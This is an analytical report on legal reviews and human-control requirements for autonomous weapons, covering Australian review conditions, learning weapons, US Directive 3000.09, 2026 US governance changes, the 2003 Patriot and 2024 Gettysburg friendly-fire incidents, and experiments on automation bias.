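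Scoring each function separately keeps a good score on one from hiding a bad score on another. A drone that recognises 99% of tanks may be useless at noticing a surrender, and the reviewer can approve the recognition software while leaving a person to watch for surrenders. But functions that each pass their own test can still fail in combination. Suppose the drone can reliably identify a passing civilian car four seconds before impact, but needs at least five seconds' notice to turn away reliably. Both functions might meet their standards, and the drone would still hit the tank with the car beside it. The engineers therefore also need to test complete attacks from launch to impact.

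Copeland wrote in March 2024 that the Defence Force would trial the functional step over the next 12 to 24 months, which would have ended the trial by March 2026. The department did not mention the trial in the AI policy it issued that month.

### How a condition reaches the operator

Suppose the imaginary drone performed well over open farmland in summer but mistook snow-covered tractors for tanks in winter. Using Australia's standard wording, the reviewer would find the drone generally lawful, with the employment consideration that forces must not let it select targets in snow. The legal office would then have to get that condition to the soldier using the drone in the field.

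*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) reported that Australia's defence organisation had no AI governance framework of its own. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) now provides part of one. It requires every AI system to have an Accountable Officer, who answers for the system at its current stage of life. This officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before handing responsibility to the next officer. The officer must also choose a suitable form of human control and ensure that users receive training in proportion to the risk.

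For the drone, the officer who manages the purchase would record the snow restriction and pass it to the officer who brings the drone into service, who would have it written into the operating manual and the training course. The restriction can weaken at each step. "No autonomous targeting in snow" might become "performance may degrade in winter conditions" in the manual and "take care in bad weather" on a training slide. An instructor who has only the slide cannot know that the original was a prohibition. The department could prevent this by requiring every later document to quote the reviewer's exact words and give the review's reference number.

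Doctrine may also be late. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, offers five draft procedures for units that use algorithms in targeting, because the formal doctrine cycle has not yet produced any.

The condition next goes to the legal adviser who helps a commander plan operations. The adviser can compare the forecast with the restriction and tell the commander to wait for a thaw. If there is only a thin frost on the fields, the adviser may think that the drone will cope, but the trials did not cover frost, and advice about one attack cannot extend the approval to new conditions. The adviser should send the question back to the reviewers, although they may be several time zones away and may also lack data on frost.

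In March 2023, the Australian Defence Force hosted a meeting in Sydney on legal reviews of autonomous weapons, attended by experts from government, universities and industry. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski summarise the results in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Articles of War, 2024). The participants listed the division of work between legal reviews and operational legal advice among their key challenges, because the system or its environment may change during deployment. An adviser must know the conditions under which the reviewers assessed the weapon to notice such a change, so a one-page summary of the trials would help more than a statement alone that the weapon is lawful.

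The Australian Department of Defence also requires testing, reviews after incidents and continuing assurance. It lists external overseers, including parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General, but does not name anyone outside the department with the specific task of checking that units observe the conditions of a legal review.

### When does a change make a weapon new?

Lawyers disagree about how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. Buchan requires a material change. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Australia's guide among others, that AI-enabled weapons need continuous review throughout their lives. He would require a new review if programmers altered defensive software to pursue attackers into their own networks, but not if engineers made a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) sets a lower threshold, under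 which any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

Australia's position is closer to Buchan's than the guide's wording suggests. The department's internal instruction requires a review of "materially modified" weapons, and its 2026 policy directs staff to seek legal advice on whether and when a review is necessary. The remaining difference is that Buchan's rule takes effect once somebody has recognised that a change is material, while Australia's governance stage gives lawyers a reason to look for such changes.

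The tank-hunting drone is a test case for the three approaches. Buchan gives a direct answer for the lighter drone, and the other entries come from applying each rule as worded.

| Change | Buchan | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier (the software that recognises tanks) | Depends on whether the drone now attacks different things | Review, because it can find tanks that it used to miss | Lawyers examine the change and review it if it is material |
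| New theatre of war | Probably no review, because the drone is the same | Review if "use" includes the place of use | Monitoring in service should pick it up |
| Lighter airframe | No review | Review if the drone can now fly further or longer | Probably no formal review |

The retrained classifier is a realistic problem. Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough of the US Army discuss a similar one in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. An enemy places tyres on its tanks, the sensors stop recognising them, and engineers update the software. Suppose, for illustration, that the update raises the share of disguised tanks the drone detects from 20% to 90%, but also raises the share of tyre-carrying lorries it mistakes for tanks from 1% to 6%. If it encounters 50 such lorries, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.5 to 3. A lawyer could not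 have known that the change was material without asking for tests on lorries. Tests should therefore be required before Buchan's rule is applied. Otherwise, the people who made the update will decide for themselves that it was minor.

US Army policy has the same gap. If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion no longer holds and the Army's central review office must issue a new one. The drone's intended use is still to destroy tanks, so the need for a new opinion depends on whether three lorries instead of half a lorry counts as a substantial change in effects. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining requires a new review. They also warn that updates may be needed within hours and that a single central office cannot keep up. One of their proposals is that headquarters review the basic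 system and legal staff in the theatre of war review later modifications.

Reviewing updates in the field is faster, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers on the battlefield will have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or access to experts who have it. Headquarters could reduce the problem by writing the tests beforehand, including tests with lorries, tractors and buses. Staff in the theatre would run them on each update and could approve it if no error rate exceeded the limit in the original review. Otherwise, they would send the results to headquarters.

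**The new theatre** exposes a weakness in a rule that covers only changes to the weapon. If forces move the drone from European farmland to a desert, the drone is unchanged, but its classifier may not have been trained on water tankers coated in sand. Under Buchan's wording, the move probably doesn't make the drone new unless the forces also adopt a new method of warfare. The British wording could cover the move, though an official might reply that attacking tanks is the same use everywhere. The reviewer can avoid this argument by limiting the original approval to an operating envelope. Use in the desert would then breach the approval unless the reviewer extended it, whether or not the drone counted as a new weapon.

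Buchan's answer on **the lighter airframe** is sensible if the only effect is a lower fuel bill, but a drone that burns less fuel can also search for longer. If its endurance rises from two hours to three, the commander's knowledge of who is in the area could be an hour further out of date. A lighter aircraft may also shake more in the wind and blur the camera's picture. A time limit in the approval would deal with the extra endurance, and a short flight trial with the blur.

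The British rule is the best at catching changes, but a full review after every software update would overwhelm the reviewers. Buchan's threshold is more practical for deciding when to conduct a full review, but it is safe only if someone first briefly checks every update, new place of use and physical alteration. Reviewers also need to watch for changes in the law, since a state may join a treaty that restricts a weapon it already owns.

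Governments have not agreed on what should trigger a review. The 2023 Sydney meeting identified this as a key challenge and produced 30 non-binding "elements of possible good practice" for reviews. Sanders and Cavdarski examined states' submissions to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023 and found that positions on legal reviews had barely developed.

Australia has since convened two more meetings. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts from eight states attended the second, in Sydney in April 2024. At the third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts spent the first day presenting their national practice, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025). These exchanges give states without a review process examples to copy, but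 they are voluntary.

### Weapons that keep learning

Developers usually stop training a system before they release it. Some future weapons may continue to learn in service, adjusting their behaviour to what they encounter on the battlefield. Such a weapon can change without an engineer's update, a new version number or a decision gate where a lawyer would learn of the change. According to Jevglevskaja, deciding when a learning system has changed enough to count as new is one of the problems that traditional reviews faced to a lesser extent or not at all.

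If a weapon continues to learn in service, an approval of the tested version may not cover the version that exists a month later. To approve both versions in advance, the reviewer would have to foresee what the weapon will encounter, how each encounter will change it, and whether the changed weapon can still comply with the law. There are far too many possible sequences of encounters to test unless the designers tightly restrict the learning.

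Some learning is harmless, such as when a gun learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle and so hits the same targets more often. But if the gun learns that vehicles are easiest to hit when they slow down at crossroads, it will do most of its shooting where civilians are likely to gather, even though its goal and list of targets have not changed. A useful trigger for re-review would therefore be an increase in the risk to civilians, or a new kind of risk, even if the weapon's purpose stays the same.

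Reviewers can impose three kinds of condition on learning.

A **frozen model** does not learn in service. Engineers collect data from the field, retrain the software at a base, test it and release it as a new version. The approval applies to a specific version, which a technician can identify by its digital fingerprint. The disadvantage is that an enemy who uses tyres to fool the drone can keep doing so until the next version arrives.

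With **bounded learning**, designers allow some behaviour to adapt and lock the rest. The weapon might adjust its aim but not its target types, search area or minimum distance from civilians. Designers can also let a limit change in one direction only, so that the weapon may learn to recognise more protected people and objects but never relax a restriction. These limits can fail in a way that is hard to see. A rule against firing within 100 metres of a civilian depends on software that recognises civilians. If learning makes that software worse, the rule remains in the program but no longer protects people. Designers should therefore keep the software that enforces a limit separate from the software that learns.

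Periodic regression tests repeat a fixed set of trials to check whether anything has become worse. They allow more learning, but they create a legal problem because Article 36 requires states to review weapons before using them. If a weapon learns something dangerous the day after a monthly test, it may operate for weeks in a way that nobody has reviewed. Each review would therefore have to cover both the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. A reviewer can judge this only if the designers have limited what the weapon can learn, so periodic tests cannot replace those limits.

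The tests can also miss a deterioration. Suppose a vehicle used to make almost no errors, and learning has raised its true error rate to 0.5%. The chance that it passes 300 independent trials without an error is:

$$(1-0.005)^{300} \approx 0.22$$

More than one time in five, the engineers would see a perfect result and conclude that nothing had changed. They would also have to test each vehicle separately, because vehicles that learn from different experiences diverge. At 300 trials per vehicle, each round for a fleet of 40 would take 12,000 trials. Simulations could supply many of these if they resemble the place where the vehicles are fighting.

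A frozen model that engineers retrain and retest between missions is the easiest of these arrangements to verify. If an army insists that the software keep learning in service, the reviewer can require limits on that learning and a date for retesting. A unit in heavy fighting may be unable to return its vehicles by that date, so the approval should also specify what happens if the test is missed. For example, the software could stop learning and revert to the last version that passed.

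## The United States directive on autonomous weapons: conditions built into design

Australia's reviewers set most of their conditions after studying a particular weapon. The United States also sets some in advance, as design requirements for every autonomous weapon. These are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. President Donald Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but the department does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

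The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after a particular column of tanks, but autonomous if the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model, because choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target under the directive. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

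### The senior review and the legal review

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. In the second, they verify that tests and training have demonstrated what the design was meant to achieve, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

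Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also under an operator's supervision
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a device that disables electronics

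The last three exemptions cover only weapons that target materiel (equipment and supplies). An autonomous weapon that targets people therefore needs the senior review, even if it only guards a gate. Buchan's vehicle with its machine gun would also need it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require anyone to report it. As the directive is worded, a waiver covers the senior review and the list of things the officials must verify, but not the legal review, testing or design requirements, which are in other parts of the directive. However, under a waiver, those officials no longer have to confirm before fielding that the forces have met these three requirements.

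The legal review is separate from the senior review, and the military departments must conduct one for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify, including those exempt from senior review. The senior officials verify that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. They also consider more than legality, so they could reject a lawful weapon because it is too easy to hack. American attorneys have limited power to attach conditions. The senior review partly makes up for this, because three officials who can refuse a weapon must check that its design meets the department's requirements.

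### Can anyone check the design requirements?

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". An investigator can check this only if the commander wrote the intentions down. For example, if the order allowed 30 minutes in an area of four square kilometres, the investigator can compare those limits with the flight log. A reviewer could ensure that the limits are recorded by requiring software that will not arm the weapon until someone has entered them. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which nobody can check until a reviewer has listed them.

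A weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. This is the easiest of the requirements to check. Engineers can set a limit of 30 minutes, leave a target in view and see whether the weapon attacks it after the limit expires. However, the wording does not specify what the weapon should do while it waits for the operator's answer. An approval could require it to treat silence as a refusal. A missile three seconds from impact when its time runs out may also have no safe way to stop, so an approval could forbid launching a missile that cannot reach its target before the deadline.

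The directive requires interfaces to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to show the system's status. An interface could, for example, make clear which actions are performed by the operator and which by the system. Engineers can test whether an interface is understandable by showing a screen to 40 trained operators and asking each what the weapon will do next. But the directive sets no pass mark, so reviewers might disagree about whether 30 correct answers are enough.

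The directive's explainability requirement is weaker than its wording suggests. A weapon's technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but the directive does not identify those personnel. It requires that they be able to explain the technology, not why the weapon chose a particular target. The department could arguably comply by employing one engineer who understands the system, even if the operators do not.

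Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. An inspector can read the procedures and watch operators carry them out. However, the directive sets no maximum time for completing them, and a clear procedure that takes 20 seconds is too slow if impact is five seconds away. Operators also have to realise that they should use the procedure, which is one of the problems raised by the Patriot missile incidents of 2003.

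Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. An auditor can check whether a team playing the enemy took part and whether it could change its tactics between trials, but cannot check "sufficient confidence" without a number. Under the directive, the under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. The goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission, and the directive expressly rejects the idea that a weapon should reach the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never engages is useless, but someone still has to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

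The rules on changes are better. After the first round of operational testing, any change to the system must be tested appropriately to make sure critical safety features still work. An inspector can check this by comparing software versions. Testers also have to look for new "operating states", such as searching, attacking or returning to base. A table called the state transition matrix shows which state can follow which. If an update allows a drone to go from "link lost" to "attacking", the matrix has changed, and the directive warns that the whole system may need new operational tests.

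A weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that its earlier approval no longer covers it. This list addresses two of the difficult cases from the discussion of Australia. Moving a tank-hunting drone from farmland to a desert changes its operating environment, and an enemy who puts tyres on tanks has adopted a new countermeasure. The word "substantially" weakens the requirement, because an official who wants to avoid a second review can argue that desert is not substantially different from farmland, unless the original approval listed the kinds of terrain it covered.

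### When the link fails

Jamming can make constant human control impossible. For such cases, the 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 directive has no separate rule on lost links. It requires designers to make failures less likely and less harmful, and lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure.

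The general requirements still give a partial answer. If the drone can no longer stay within its limits on time and area, it must stop or ask the operator, and without a link it can only stop. If it can stay within them, the directive does not require it to stop just because nobody is watching. A designer can therefore choose among three responses.

| Response to a lost link | Advantage | Danger |
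|---|---|---|
| **Return** to the launch site or a meeting point | The forces keep the drone, and it attacks nobody | The enemy may follow it back to its operators, and it may get lost if the enemy also jams satellite navigation |
| **Abort** by landing, or by crashing in a place chosen beforehand | The attack ends quickly | The drone may leave explosives where a farmer or a child finds them |
| **Continue** within limits fixed beforehand | Jamming alone does not defeat the drone | Nobody can call off the attack if a civilian arrives or a soldier surrenders |

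The third response depends on how long the operator's last view of the area stays accurate. Suppose the operator could see that there were no civilians in the search area or within a distance $d$ of it. If the fastest civilian travels at speed $v$, the earliest anyone could enter is after:

$$t = \frac{d}{v}$$

If the area is clear for two kilometres around, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour needs 24 minutes to reach it, and a car at 60 kilometres an hour needs two. A reviewer could therefore let the drone continue for two minutes near a road, or for longer where no vehicle can pass. The calculation assumes that the operator saw everyone, which is doubtful in a village where people may be in cellars.

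It also does not protect a soldier who surrenders, since raising one's hands takes about a second. Continuing is therefore much easier to justify against empty vehicles than against people.

The reported fully autonomous drone attack on soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, illustrates the difficulty. "Fully autonomous" could mean that the drone found the soldiers and chose to attack them without an operator. More loosely, it could mean that the operator chose the target and the drone completed the attack after the link failed. The American directive does not govern the war in Ukraine, but under its terms the first drone would be autonomous and, because it attacks people, would need the senior review. The second could be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. A soldier who dropped their rifle in the last few seconds would be in equal danger from both, because no person could stop either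 attack.

The exemption from senior review covers only semi-autonomous weapons that have no intended autonomous mode. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the enemy jams it does not qualify, even if its designers describe that autonomy as a backup.

For a drone that attacks vehicles, a reviewer could set the condition that after losing its link, the drone has up to two minutes to complete an attack inside the marked area on a vehicle that the operator has already selected, and may not select another. A drone that attacks people should abort if it loses its link. Technicians can test both rules by switching off the radio during the search, just after the operator selects a target, and a few seconds before impact.

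One military objection to the stricter rule is that if every drone aborts when it loses contact, an enemy with enough jammers can defeat them all. Commanders who lose drones this way will ask for an autonomous mode, probably in a hurry and perhaps through a waiver. Reviewers who expect this can have engineers test such a mode beforehand and can decide where, if anywhere, the forces may use it.

### Does "appropriate" set a minimum?

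Defenders of the directive argue that "appropriate" lets the degree of control fit the weapon, whereas a single fixed rule would be too strict for some weapons or too loose for others. American diplomats have also argued for this flexibility in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. A ship's gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be hit while an operator considers each shot. A drone that searches for lorries for an hour leaves an operator plenty of time to approve each strike.

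Critics reply that the word "appropriate" sets no minimum. A manufacturer could argue that the decision to launch its weapon is the appropriate level of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. The experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) read it similarly.

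Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told reporters that the directive sets requirements and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. According to Lawfare, however, some department leaders had treated the review in the 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

The defenders are right that a general policy needs a flexible word, since it has to cover both the ship's gun and the drone. But approvals under a flexible policy need to be specific, and the directive does not require the three officials to record what level of judgement they considered appropriate for each weapon. An approval could state, for instance, that an operator must see live video of every target and have at least ten seconds to refuse. Without such a statement, the commander has to interpret "appropriate"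 again.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the approvals contain such sentences. A 2019 report for Congress, which Human Rights Watch cites, found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. An official asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) later reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which systems had been, or would be, subject to the updated process. The absence of known reviews could mean that the forces have built only exempt weapons, that the reviews are secret, or that officials wrongly classified some weapons as semi-autonomous.

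A Senate committee has proposed rules that are closer to a minimum standard. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the senior review into law. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an engagement. They would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how the weapons selected targets. The bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses.

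An inspector could check whether a weapon has a recorder or a manual control much more easily than whether its level of human judgement is appropriate. A manual control that works by radio would still fail if the link were lost. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Congress had not passed a final bill by early December.

### Who grants and enforces approvals in December 2026?

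In the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (5 June 2026), Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and required a review of it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. No public record shows that the department met the deadline, although it could have issued a text without publishing it.

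The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Operators cannot monitor a drone that has lost its communications link, so those drafting the update will have to decide whether limits set before launch are enough. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement.

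The memorandum also limits the conditions suppliers can impose. Liang recounts that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on or prevent its use. This makes military sense, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle. It also means the restrictions on an autonomous weapon have to come from the government's own rules and reviews.

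Later that month, Hegseth created a single manager for most smaller drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, and the software that makes them autonomous, through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). (The Department of War is a secondary name for the Department of Defense, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.) The manager decides whether programmes pass their acquisition milestones, oversees operational tests, sets safety certification standards and can halt the fielding of any system. The largest acquisition programmes stay outside the manager's authority.

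Hegseth's memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the senior review. The directive describes its approvals as supplementary to other requirements, so on paper a new autonomous drone needs both the manager's decision and the approval of the three officials. On acquisition matters for these programmes, the manager outranks everyone except the secretary and the deputy secretary. If the under secretary for acquisition refused to approve a drone that the manager wanted to field, the manager could call the refusal an acquisition matter, and the under secretary could call it a policy matter. The deputy secretary, who is the manager's direct superior and grants waivers from the senior review, would probably have to settle the dispute.

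The planned Autonomous Warfare Command raises a similar question. Hegseth announced the command, which would speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the forces, on 30 September 2026. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the department wants it to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The published timetable does not cover who will approve weapons.

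Under the current directive, the commander would have the same duties as the heads of other combatant commands. These include using autonomous weapons only in ways that fit their testing and approval, and getting specific approval before using an exempt weapon outside its exemption. But Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying weapons. The directive assigns testing, operator training and legal reviews to the military departments, the defence agencies and only one combatant command, Special Operations Command. If the new command starts developing its own weapons, the department should add it to that list. Otherwise, people could argue about who has to arrange the legal review of a weapon that is already in use.

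Enforcement also depends on enough staff. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. That office sets the standards for realistic testing and decides when changes to a weapon's operating states call for more tests. The department is also trying to speed up approvals, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memo intended to reform its lengthy processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons could be exempt from the senior review because they defend bases and vehicles against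 materiel targets, which would leave the legal review and the ordinary acquisition process as the main checks on them.

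## The 2003 Patriot incidents and experiments on automation bias

The American directive relies on trained operators who understand what a weapon is doing and can step in when it goes wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews in this role shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. They were using Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defense system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky and its computer classifies them. Depending on the mode, operators either give the order to fire or watch the system fire by itself and can stop it. In both incidents, the system classified an aircraft as a missile, and people decided to fire at it.

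### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, on their screen. It appeared to be coming straight at them. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings.

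Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria had to cover the many models available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew checked the aircraft by sending a query through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a failed power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture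 of the airspace that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly.

According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on both incidents. The board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, so its figure is probably more reliable, though the two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters when writing a condition, because a crew may have time to call headquarters in a minute but not in ten seconds. The board also found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

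US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The crew would also have met a condition that a trained person must approve every shot.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three groups of operators "increasingly confident" that they were tracking one hostile missile. The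 command centre ordered two missiles to be fired, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The summary shows that three groups can agree on a wrong conclusion, but it does not explain how anyone mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

### Why the crews trusted the machine

Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but operators' training did not cover this. Instead, Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army drilled crews in routines and tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The British board similarly found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq.

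The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. They also mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft, which was about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18% of the eleven targets they engaged. A crew who knew how rare enemy missiles were would have had good reason to doubt the symbol on their screen.

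An Army briefing soon after the incidents recommended manual operation. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the briefing also urged units to avoid "autonomous fire units". "Autonomous" here probably means a battery operating without its headquarters, as the one that shot down the Tornado was, rather than a weapon that selects its own targets.

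The Army found it hard to deliver better training. The crews it prepared to test new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006 completed their training events but did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley writes that mistaken shootdowns, and the circumstances that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. These crews would have satisfied a condition that operators complete a course. To be useful, the condition has to specify what operators must be able to do afterwards.

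### The Navy's different approach

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system, which does a similar job at sea. The two systems have similar modes, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track on an Aegis ship, and a 1991 training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

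The Navy's approach also failed in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, overlooked this and reported a descending military aircraft. Their error differed from that of the Patriot crews, who had accepted a wrong classification.

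The 1991 manual also instructed sailors that if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, a ship's crew that distrusted its equipment would be about as dangerous to an aircraft with a broken transponder, like the Tornado, as a Patriot crew that trusted its system.

On 22 December 2024, a month after CSET published its study, another Aegis ship, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18. The ship was defending a carrier group in the Red Sea against Houthi drones and missiles, and its crew mistook the returning jet for a cruise missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship fired a second missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Navy investigators found that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly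 in the preceding weeks, but the sailors on duty did not know that it wasn't working. They also found that the sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators blamed both the equipment and the captain's decision, which they called "neither responsible nor prudent".

Based on the Tornado and Gettysburg incidents, a reviewer could require that the operator's screen show when IFF is not working or codes are missing, and that automatic engagement be unavailable until someone fixes the problem. A technician can test this by unplugging the IFF equipment.

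### What the experiments measured

Incidents show that trained people sometimes approve a machine's mistakes, but not how often they do so. Experiments can measure how often this happens, although the participants are not under real attack.

The largest of these experiments, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz is the official whose Pentagon office revised Directive 3000.09.) Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more under time pressure, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was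 right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

How likely people were to change their answer after advice from the AI depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge, experience and familiarity. The likelihood was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The percentages include people who correctly changed a wrong answer, so they are not error rates.

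In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as AI background and practice scores.

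This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to training, and they surveyed the two groups three years apart. They also acknowledge that the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something the machine did not flag. The cadets took an online survey for a few bonus points, and in the easier rounds they could check each aircraft against a guide, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a symbol and no transponder signal to go on.

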